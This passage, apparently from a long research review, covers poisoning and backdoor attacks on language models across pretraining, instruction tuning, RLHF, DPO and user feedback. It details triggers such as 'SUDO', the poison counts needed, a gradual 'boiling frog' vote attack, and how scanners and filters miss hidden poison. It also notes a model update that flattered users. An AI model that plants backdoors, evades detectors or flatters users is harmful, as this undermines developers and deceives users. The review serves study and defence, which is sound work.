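If perplexity rises from 20 to 21, for example, Δ is 0.05. They found that Δ roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the fraction of training tokens that are poisoned, and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. The exponent a determines how quickly Δ shrinks as ε falls. Cutting ε to a tenth cuts Δ to a hundredth if a = 2, to a tenth if a = 1, and to nearly a third if a = 0.5.

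Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training moves a model towards the point where its loss is smallest. A little poison shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss increases with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model of this kind gives a whole-number exponent, generally 2. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the length of training.

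To explain this, the team studied a simpler learner, a form of linear regression, that they could analyse exactly. Each training example informs the learner about only one of many coordinates. Some clean examples are extreme but informative: the probability that one exceeds a size t is t^(−q), so extremes are rarer when q is larger. The learner clips everything beyond a threshold τ, much as ANTIDOTE limited the influence of extreme traffic. A higher threshold preserves more of the rare clean information but gives each poisoned example more influence. The best compromise depends on how much data each coordinate receives:

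- **Plenty of data.** Every coordinate receives many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each coordinate by about ετ, and clipping costs about τ^(−(q−1)). The damage is the square of their sum. The two balance when τ is about ε^(−1/q), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).
- **Little data.** A coordinate receives only a few examples. Most get no poison at all, but where a poisoned example lands, there are too few clean ones to outweigh it, and the squared error is about τ². The total damage is about ετ² from the poison plus τ^(−q) from clipping. These balance when τ is about ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

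For q = 2 the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. Simulations of the simple learner matched both predictions. The learner's connection to real language models depends on further assumptions, which Halder and colleagues present as hypotheses.

The team compared models at about the same number of training tokens, so doubling the poison rate also doubled the amount of poison. A power law in the poison rate therefore does not by itself prove that the rate matters rather than the amount. The curves for the poisoned spam filters of the 2000s had the same weakness. The team also used higher poison rates than researchers who plant backdoors, and warns that the law may not hold at very low rates.

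### Why clean data dilute some poison and not other poison

One way to reconcile these results is to ask which clean examples are relevant to the behaviour the attacker wants to change, though the papers don't test this interpretation directly.

Suppose that a model's response to a certain kind of input is the average of what its training data show for that input. N clean examples show the value c, and m poisoned examples show the value p. The poison then shifts the response by

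(p − c) × m / (N + m)

If an attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, all the clean data counts towards N, so when the dataset doubles, the attacker has to double m to keep the same shift. Normal traffic limited the centroid detector's drift in the same way, by pulling the centre back. If the attacker instead uses a trigger that never occurs in clean text, N is zero, and the shift is p − c no matter how much clean data without the trigger is added.

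A neural network learns in small steps, so planting a backdoor takes repeated training on the trigger, although the formula, taken literally, implies that one poisoned example is enough. This gradual learning would explain why the required number of poisoned examples depends heavily on the learning rate and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The learner that Halder and colleagues analysed behaves similarly, in that poison has most influence on coordinates that few clean examples reach.

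Souly and colleagues do not cite the centroid result or any other work on the old detectors. They present the constant number as an experimental finding and do not propose a mechanism that could be used to predict which other attacks would also need a constant number.

Several results fit this explanation badly, or only after some adjustment:

The biased comments had no trigger, but their effect still tracked the amount of poison more closely than its share. The explanation still holds if clean web pages rarely say which company is better, because N would then be small even though the companies' names are common. Graf and colleagues did not count such pages. An experiment could check this by comparing a pair of companies that people argue about constantly with a pair that people rarely mention together.

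When Carlini and Terzis attacked single pictures at a fixed poison rate, they succeeded half as often in a dataset five times as large, even though they used five times as much poison. A constant number of poisoned examples therefore can't be enough at every dataset size. The target was an ordinary picture, and a larger dataset probably contains more pictures like it with correct captions. If so, a targeted attack without a trigger falls somewhere between a backdoor and a general shift.

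The file path worked far better on the agents than the rare string did, so the trigger's rarity in clean data was not all that mattered. The two tests also used different tasks. The path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural, while the rare string accompanied unrelated tasks. In the formula, p and c were closer together for the path, so the poison had less to change.

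Clean training can also weaken a backdoor without showing the trigger, as the German questions with English answers did. The simple average cannot represent this effect. A network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so training it never to answer in German also affects its triggered answers. Clean data that oppose the planted behaviour in general may therefore remove it even when nobody knows the trigger. Ordinary clean data do this much more slowly. In the 13-billion-parameter run by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor still took hold even though the poisoned documents were about a billion clean tokens apart on average, compared with 48 million in the smallest model's standard run.

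The formula doesn't explain why larger models kept more of the agent backdoor but less of the bias towards a company. In both cases the later training was clean and the models had seen the same poison rate. A preference of a few percentage points may be easier to overwrite than a specific command. Larger models may also learn to distinguish what commenters claim from what an assistant should answer. Neither team tested these explanations.

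### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues did not see vulnerability level off as models grew, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to check. Many developers now also add a stage of training on more high-quality text between pretraining and instruction tuning. The team does not know whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive that stage better or worse than the ones they tested.

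The planted behaviours were also simple. The backdoored models wrote nonsense, changed language, obeyed a request they should have refused, or repeated a fixed command. A more serious attack might make a coding agent insert a different security flaw into each program it edits, so the agent would have to work out what to write each time. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such an attack would need more poison.

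## 2023–2026: Poisoning instructions, preferences and user feedback

How much a dishonest contributor can influence a model after pretraining depends on the stage of training. In instruction tuning, contributors can write the answers that the model learns to give. In preference tuning, they may only be able to choose between two answers, and their choices affect what users see only after further training.

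### A hundred examples in the instruction data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model treat any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive. They trained open models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five of which they poisoned. Each task was to decide either whether a text was favourable or whether it was abusive. They then inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from 13 other tasks of this kind and counted how often the model called them positive.

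With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model got 92.8% of these texts wrong when the examples had false labels and 55.6% when the labels were correct. With 400 correctly labelled poisoned examples, it got 77.6% wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary text didn't suffer. The attack worked even when the trigger was "this talentless actor", which the model had presumably learned to read as an insult. Wan and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so they couldn't tell whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in their fine-tuning runs, and their results suggested that the number mattered.

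To choose the poisoned texts, the team considered a much simpler learner that gives each word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up, rather as a spam filter does. When this learner trains on a text labelled positive, the trigger's weight rises in proportion to

x(1 − p)

where x is the number of times the trigger occurs and p is the probability that the learner already gives to "positive". A text that mentions the trigger three times and has a p of 0.22 scores 2.34. One that mentions it once and has a p of 0.92 scores only 0.08. The best correctly labelled poison is therefore a text that is only just positive and looks negative to the model. Wan and colleagues ranked candidates by a combination of these two quantities. It helped less consistently than the theory suggests, since random mislabelled examples did better on the favourable-or-not tasks and much worse on the abuse tasks. The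 dictionary attack on SpamBayes had used the same sort of word-by-word reasoning in 2008, but Wan's team doesn't cite it.

In a second experiment, the trigger was meant to spoil the model's output on any task. The number of training tasks containing poison mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples confined to two tasks, the trigger lowered test scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points in an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, it lowered them by 43 to 46 points. Larger models were easier to poison in the first experiment but harder to poison in the second.

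The team's main defence was to discard the examples with the highest loss. After two passes through the data, half of the poison was in the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, and removing those examples before retraining cut the error rate on triggered texts to 35.2%. After six passes, the model had fitted the poison, and the defender would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poison.

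Unlike film reviews, a lot of instruction data has no true label. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) deals with open-ended questions, where someone checking the data can't call an answer wrong just because it recommends one brand among several good ones. This blurs the old distinction between false and correct labels. Harmless-looking answers can also do damage without any trigger. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), 100 examples picked from benign data badly weakened a model's safeguards, and most of the damage remained after further training on a normal dataset. However, the first round of training used only those 100 examples, which an outside contributor could hardly arrange.

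### The reward model and the model it trains

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The language model then writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests, ends each with the trigger "SUDO", and always prefers the more harmful answer. They simulated this rater by adding the trigger to some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public dataset and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

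| Poisoned comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Corrupting 212 comparisons was enough to push the reward model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The final language model was much harder to change. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when the rater had corrupted about 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000). Rando and Tramèr thought corrupting that many might be impractical.

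Part of the gap comes from how weakly the reward model is corrupted at 0.5%. With the trigger present, it prefers the harmful answer only 57.5% of the time, which gives the language model a weak training signal. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the figures for 4% and 5% are nearly the same and only 5% produced a working backdoor. The attacker also has less control in the last stage, where the poisoned prompts appear again but the language model writes the answers. The reward model can't reinforce a harmful answer that the language model never generates, and more poisoned prompts create more chances for one to appear. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates false labels because it has to work with honest raters, who disagree so often that a reward model matching 73% of their choices counts as a strong one.

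Attackers who targeted a single topic needed to poison less of the data. Poisoning 3% was enough when every poisoned example concerned murder, though the backdoor then worked mainly for questions about murder. A general attack at 3% also succeeded when the language model was trained on the prompts twice, but it was weaker than an attack at 5% with one pass. Rando and Tramèr inferred that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rate, since training on the same prompt twice may affect a model less than training on two different ones.

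### Preference poisoning from 2024 to 2026

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Because DPO has no separate reward model, it removes one of the obstacles that Rando and Tramèr's attacker faced.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of a preference dataset by working a name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, into the preferred answers. The trigger was the everyday question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often six of the models mentioned each name.

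| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |

The poison rate is the same in every cell, yet the attack almost never works in some and almost always works in others. Model size explains little of this variation. The larger Llama-2 resisted better than the smaller one, but the smallest of the three Qwen models resisted best. Anyone who had tested Llama-2-7b only with Tesla would have concluded that it was safe. A single threshold such as 5% therefore shouldn't be treated as a general property of preference tuning.

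Two papers from October 2026 continue this work. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a result similar to Rando and Tramèr's, but without a reward model. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, models learned to rank the attacker's answers higher but only sometimes wrote such answers. The paper suggests that this is because DPO rewards the relative probability of two answers. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer one in a thousand. If training lowers the rejected answer's probability to one in ten million, the model now prefers the attacker's answer but still almost never writes it. The poisoned training also raised one model's helpfulness score by 18.3 percentage points, so the data would have looked good to a developer who checked that benchmark.

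*DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attacker alters the images imperceptibly and leaves the answers and their ranking unchanged. Poisoning 2% of the preference data in this way was enough for a high success rate. Larger models were again not reliably safer, since a model with 2 billion parameters was easier to attack on one task and its 8-billion-parameter relative was easier to attack on another.

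### The rater as an expensive classifier

Newsome and colleagues had described this arrangement in general terms in 2006. In their account, a learner starts with a classifier that takes too much work to apply to everything and trains a second one that takes less. For worms the first classifier was the monitored server, and for spam it was the user, who can sort a few hundred messages by hand but not all of them. Human raters likewise can't score every answer a language model writes during training, so the developer trains a reward model on a sample of their ratings. The developer then uses the reward model to train a third system, the language model, which has no counterpart in the spam filter.

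Newsome's team distinguished attackers who fool the costly classifier into giving wrong labels from those who manipulate what it labels. The same division works for the later attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | What stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fake flows against Polygraph (2006) | The label, by fooling the flow classifier | The worm's own traffic |
| Red herrings, Newsome and colleagues | The content of the worm | The label |
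| "SUDO", Rando and Tramèr | The prompt and the rater's choice | The two answers |
| Brand names, Fu and colleagues | The prompt and the preferred answer | The order of the answers |
| Altered images, *DPOison-VL* | The image | The answers and their order |

The division matters for defence. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. They point out that a developer could give these jobs to two people. An honest rater would then pick the harmless answer whatever word ended the prompt, and the attack would fail. This would not stop the altered images, because a second rater would see nothing odd in the picture and agree with the first. Checking flows on a real server had failed against red herrings for the same reason.

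### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on ratings from the public, who are cheaper than paid raters but much harder to vet. The best-known warning about learning from the public is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The episode is poor evidence of how much Tay learned from users, because some of its worst messages were ones that users had asked it to repeat.

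In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of what a user can do with only prompts and votes. Such a user can't write the model's answers, so to reinforce a false statement they have to get the model to produce it. Ideally it does so only some of the time, because training changes little when the model would almost always give that answer anyway. The team therefore asked the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and voted for the false one when it came up. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time when prompted this way. The training used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned.

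In one experiment the false statement described an invented animal, the "wag". Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. An attacker who had direct access to the training data and could also write the answers reached 97%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the attack that reached 51% made the model unsure about wags without teaching it that they exist.

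For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% when the team mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, and they concluded that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. They suggest that ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

The wag and the fake news mostly disappeared from the model's answers to open-ended questions, where it had to produce the falsehood itself. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, with 60% of the model's programs switching off a security check on web connections after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues think making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. They also repeated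 the wag experiment with DPO and called the effect comparable, but they report 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones, much lower than 51% or 65%.

The users in this study were simulated, and the model was trained on their votes only once. A real service would collect new votes on the changed model and train it again.

### What a boiling frog would look like here

In the boiling-frog attack on the traffic detector, each week's poison made the next week's look more normal. Preference tuning has a feature that could allow something similar. Both common methods penalise the model for moving too far from a reference version, usually the model as it was before the update. In the reinforcement-learning version, training maximises

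average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly it counts. With this measure, the best possible update multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. The penalty limits each step. It doesn't limit the total if the updated model becomes the next reference.

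Suppose an attacker's votes give a false answer a small advantage, with Δ/β = 0.5, and that the model starts by giving this answer 1% of the time. One update raises that to 1.6%, which a developer would struggle to notice. If nobody votes the other way and each update starts from the last, the answer appears 11% of the time after five updates, 60% after ten and over 99% after twenty. No single update adds more than about 12 percentage points, so a developer who compared each version only with its predecessor might never see anything alarming, though a comparison with the original would show the whole change. The attack also gets easier, because the attacker no longer needs a trick to elicit a false answer that the model already gives now and then.

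Honest users may stop this by voting against the false answer, much as normal traffic held back the centroid detector's drift, but they have to see it first. If the answer appears only with a rare trigger, or on a subject few people ask about, the attacker may be almost the only voter.

There is some theory about how many votes an attacker would need. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a limit for a method that adjusts a model over b rounds of user preferences. If an attacker controls m of the s preferences in each round, the probability that the final model changes at all is at most

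(2m + 1)b / √(2πs)

With a million preferences per round and ten of them hostile, this comes to 8% after 10 rounds and 84% after 100, so the guarantee weakens with each round. The number of hostile votes needed to threaten it grows with the square root of s. With four times as many users, an attacker would need twice as many votes, which is half the share. This requirement falls between the fixed counts and the fixed shares of earlier results. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) computes guarantees against attackers who adapt while a system is learning. It tests them on ratings of chatbot answers, but with a very simple reward model that adds up weighted features of the text.

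### Poison in two stages of training

The closest thing to a gradual attack on a language model is probably an experiment by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned the instruction data and then the preference data, so the second attack began from a model already altered by the first. In the first attack, they replaced refusals with harmful answers after a trigger phrase. These are the results with DPO for a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The paper gives percentages, and the counts assume that the team used its entire preference dataset, which Rando and Tramèr also used.

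| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as the same total budget of 1.5%, divided differently. But the divided attack needs considerably fewer altered examples, because 23 altered refusals replace more than 200 altered comparisons. The researchers also describe an "illusion" in which each attack looks negligible by itself. That fits the first row but hardly the second, where poisoning the preference data alone worked nearly every time.

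It fits reinforcement learning better. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, and poisoned refusals followed by clean training also did almost nothing, but the two together worked on all but the smallest model. This casts some doubt on the 5% threshold from 2023, because Rando and Tramèr had also used their poisoned data in the earlier instruction stage. They say the attack works without this, but Sanderson's team, using newer models, found that it mostly fails.

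Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference tuning "deactivates" an instruction backdoor, but their three-stage test suggests that it removes the backdoor rather than hiding it. When they put a clean round of DPO between the poisoned refusals and the poisoned reward model, the later poison could no longer bring the backdoor back. A single clean round might therefore undo the earlier work of an attacker who poisons training in stages.

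Whether a later round of clean training removes a backdoor would depend on what that round teaches. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on poisoned examples of reasoning, then applied DPO with 10,000 clean samples of mathematical reasoning. The attack still succeeded more than half of the time. The mathematics had no direct bearing on the behaviour that this attack had planted, whereas Sanderson's clean data consisted of judgements about harmful answers, which was the behaviour that backdoor targeted.

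### Drift that nobody intended

A model's behavior can also change substantially without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The users who voted for flattering answers were presumably sincere. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode as an example of the risks of learning from users.

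From the developer's side this would look a lot like gradual poisoning, since the behaviour shifts a little with each update and every rating looks normal. But finding and banning hostile accounts would help only against poisoning, not flattery. Honest votes, which pull a poisoned model back if users dislike what it has begun to do, push a flattering model further.

No public study appears to have run slow poisoning over many updates of a large deployed model. Hillel's team trained once, and Sanderson's went through two or three stages of different kinds. *Layer of Truth* (2025) followed models through long further pretraining on poisoned text. After thousands of steps, one model with 3 billion parameters still gave Marseille as the capital of France, but it had also begun to write like someone on a travel forum, which a developer would have noticed. The study also didn't collect new data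 from people using the altered model. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) is closer in approach. Its attacker secretly prepares a model over many updates while accuracy stays within a normal range, then ruins it with a single batch of data. This requires detailed calculations on the model itself, which an ordinary chatbot user can't make.

A proper study would need at least two copies of one model, updated on the same schedule with feedback from similar honest users. One copy would also receive a small, steady share of hostile votes. Changes common to both copies would be drift, and any difference between them would be the effect of the poison. The researchers would compare every version with both the original and its predecessor, and record which update, if any, first triggered the developer's usual checks. To learn whether spreading out the hostile votes had helped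 the attack, they would also have to give another copy the same number all at once. They could then stop the attack and see whether honest votes reversed its effect.

The result would probably depend on how the developer retrains. Newsome and colleagues assumed that a learner keeps all its old samples, and warned that an attacker could otherwise stop it from ever settling on a correct classifier. A developer who retrained the original model each time on all the feedback so far would prevent the attacker from shifting the starting point between rounds, though the old poison would stay in the data. Training the latest version on only the newest votes takes less computation, but a boiling-frog attack should work best against this method. Outsiders could test both methods on a small open model with simulated users, but only the companies that run large chatbots have the real votes.

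## 2023–2026: Filtering large corpora and checking trained models

Before training, developers of large models discard most of the web text they collect. They do this mainly to improve the model, and any protection against poisoning is a by-product.

### What a web page goes through

Graf and colleagues ran web pages through the public filters behind Dolma 3. These apply four kinds of check:

1. Rules discard pages from blocklisted addresses and pages with too little text, odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition.
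2. A language classifier keeps a page if it puts the probability of English above 65%. The page must also contain at least two very common words, such as "the".
3. A quality classifier scores the page, which stays if it beats a threshold for its topic. Developers typically train such classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value.
4. Deduplication removes repeated documents.

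Only the blocklist checks a page's origin, and it covers only sites already identified. The other checks depend on how the text reads. In one simulation, Graf's team inserted a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page passed with a quality score nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. Deduplication didn't affect whether inserted comments survived because, like the other filters, it works on whole documents, and the pages around the comments differ.

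### What rewriting removes

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase between 257 and 310 pages for each of four kinds of poison, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned pages an attacker would need for 250 to keep their poison after rephrasing.

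| Poison | What had to survive | Pages where it did | Pages needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% | 20,800 |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% | 25,000 |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | 3,700 |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | 380 |

The rewriting model drops random characters because they have no meaning to paraphrase, but a good paraphrase preserves a fluent false claim. The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, so rewriting mostly broke the link between the answer and its trigger. Graf's team examined the rewritten text but did not train models on it.

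In the SpamBayes tests, RONI had similarly rejected every message stuffed with dictionary words but few of those aimed at a single email. Both defences work against poison that looks odd. An attacker who knows this can write normal-looking text, which may even work better. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, ordinary prose was more effective poison than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could look for.

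The harmful content also doesn't have to be in the data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), poison that made up less than 0.005% of the data taught a language model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training text, so a filter looking for that sequence would have found nothing.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. After training on the remaining answers, a "student" model named cats as its favourite animal more often.

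This worked only between related models. When the team trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Phantom Transfer*. One explanation is that copying the teacher's habits with numbers shifts the student's other answers towards the teacher's only if both models started from the same weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile even between related models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and it vanished when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers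 when the test used the same instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The team could not examine the stronger results on OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary questions and answers, and the preference passed between unrelated models. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B named Ronald Reagan in 74% of test answers and Qwen3-14B in 96%. Models trained on clean data never named him. The strength of the effect was hard to predict, since data that favoured Catholicism produced rates of only 40% and 12% in the same two models. The team suspects that different models learn similar associations between wording and subject during pretraining, but it hasn't identified which features of the text carry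 the preference.

### Filters built to catch poison

Draganov and colleagues tried two main filters on this data. One looked for words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset, and the other was a language model that judged each example. They tested each filter with and without information about the attack.

| Data | Flagged by word frequency | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
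| Backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Clean data | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Hidden preference, filter uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Hidden preference, filter informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The filters flagged the hidden preference about as often as they flagged clean data, or less often, so their alarms told the defender nothing.

When Draganov's team built the dataset, it removed every example in which a similar judge detected the preference, so the attack was in effect already adapted to the judge. The judge's failure is therefore better evidence of how such judges perform against a careful attacker than of how well they work in general.

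In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, so filters that look for outliers had no clean majority to compare with. The vote among micro-models failed for the same reason when the same packet appeared in every slice. Four filters of this type, published between 2008 and 2021, left attack success rates of 30% to 82% on GPT-4.1 Mini.

Needing so much poison also limits who could carry out the attack. The preference depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who contributes a few hundred answers to a large dataset would probably fail, but the supplier of the whole dataset, or whoever controls the model that wrote it, could succeed.

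Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better than filtering. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of answers naming Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, and the share naming Catholicism fell from 66% to 32%, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. But mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

Rare poison can get past filters too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested whether three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge could find them. The detectors were set to flag 2% of the data. Flagging 2% at random would have caught about two poisoned examples, and most configurations caught none. Anomaly detectors can only find poison that is unusual in some feature they measure, and rare poison may not be.

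Filters have done better on captioned images, where they can compare the picture with the text. The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned datasets, while three other filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. These tests covered a fixed list of attacks, and the sanitization attacks of 2018 suggest that the result may not hold against someone who designs poison for this particular filter.

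If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for an attack to succeed, a filter that catches 90% of them may not stop it. When a filter catches a share R of the poison and the rest is just as effective, the attacker needs 1/(1 − R) times as many examples. That is 1.08 times as many at a catch rate of 7.4%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need nearly perfect recall, but a tenfold increase could still stop an attacker who has to place each document by hand.

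### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

After a model misbehaves, a developer can look for the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, starting from prompts that triggered the backdoor. Methods that compared examples by their gradients (the weight changes each example would cause in training) did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

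Attribution can find targeted poison that RONI would miss, because the investigator already has an example of the bad behaviour. The investigator therefore can't use it before the first incident. A dataset of 5,000 examples is also tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

Methods that estimate the effect of removing a single example may still share RONI's other weakness. If 250 examples all teach the same backdoor, each could get a low score.

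### Searching a finished model

A developer who can't find the poison in the data can look for a backdoor in the model. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to make a model reproduce memorised poisoned text, then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a group of six models whose backdoors produced varied insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most.

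Using many similar examples helped attackers evade the filters of 2018, because each example made the others harder to filter out. But this repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise the examples, and the scanner relies on that memorisation.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Zero alarms would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 5%, and a rate as high as 20% can't be firmly ruled out. A website that scanned a thousand models, one of them poisoned, would get about 50 false alarms at a 5% rate. Test collections contain a much higher share of models with backdoors, about half in experiments described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

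The TrojAI experiments also include trigger inversion, which searches for a phrase that makes the model give the same output to many unrelated prompts, and scores the model by how often the phrase works. The method doesn't require the model to have memorised its training data, but it assumes that the backdoor has a fixed output.

It can be hard to get a model to reproduce poison it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. If the true rate is one in 512, a defender needs about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing a related one, and must then recognise it. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made the relevant text stand out.

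Some triggers aren't fixed strings. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned models, includes one model that responds to prompts written in Gen Z slang and another that responds to a name that a search for recurring strings can't recover, because it never appears in the training data.

Questioning the model has had mixed results. Draganov and colleagues asked their models directly about their preferences and had another model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged a model with a hidden preference that needed no trigger in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Detection was much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model over several turns, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

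Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their reported score was above 99%, meaning that they almost always ranked a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen normal one. Some were built without knowledge of the trigger. However, researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave.

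Developers can also try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, one version of their language-switching backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A short test therefore can't show which backdoors will last. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites better removal through targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well despite harmful changes to its internal activity. Like the adversarial training Tao and colleagues proposed in 2021, this doesn't require the defender to identify the poison.

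### Limiting what an attacker can reach

Controls on where data come from don't depend on whether poison looks odd, is rare or does visible harm by itself. Graf and colleagues suggest three for web text:

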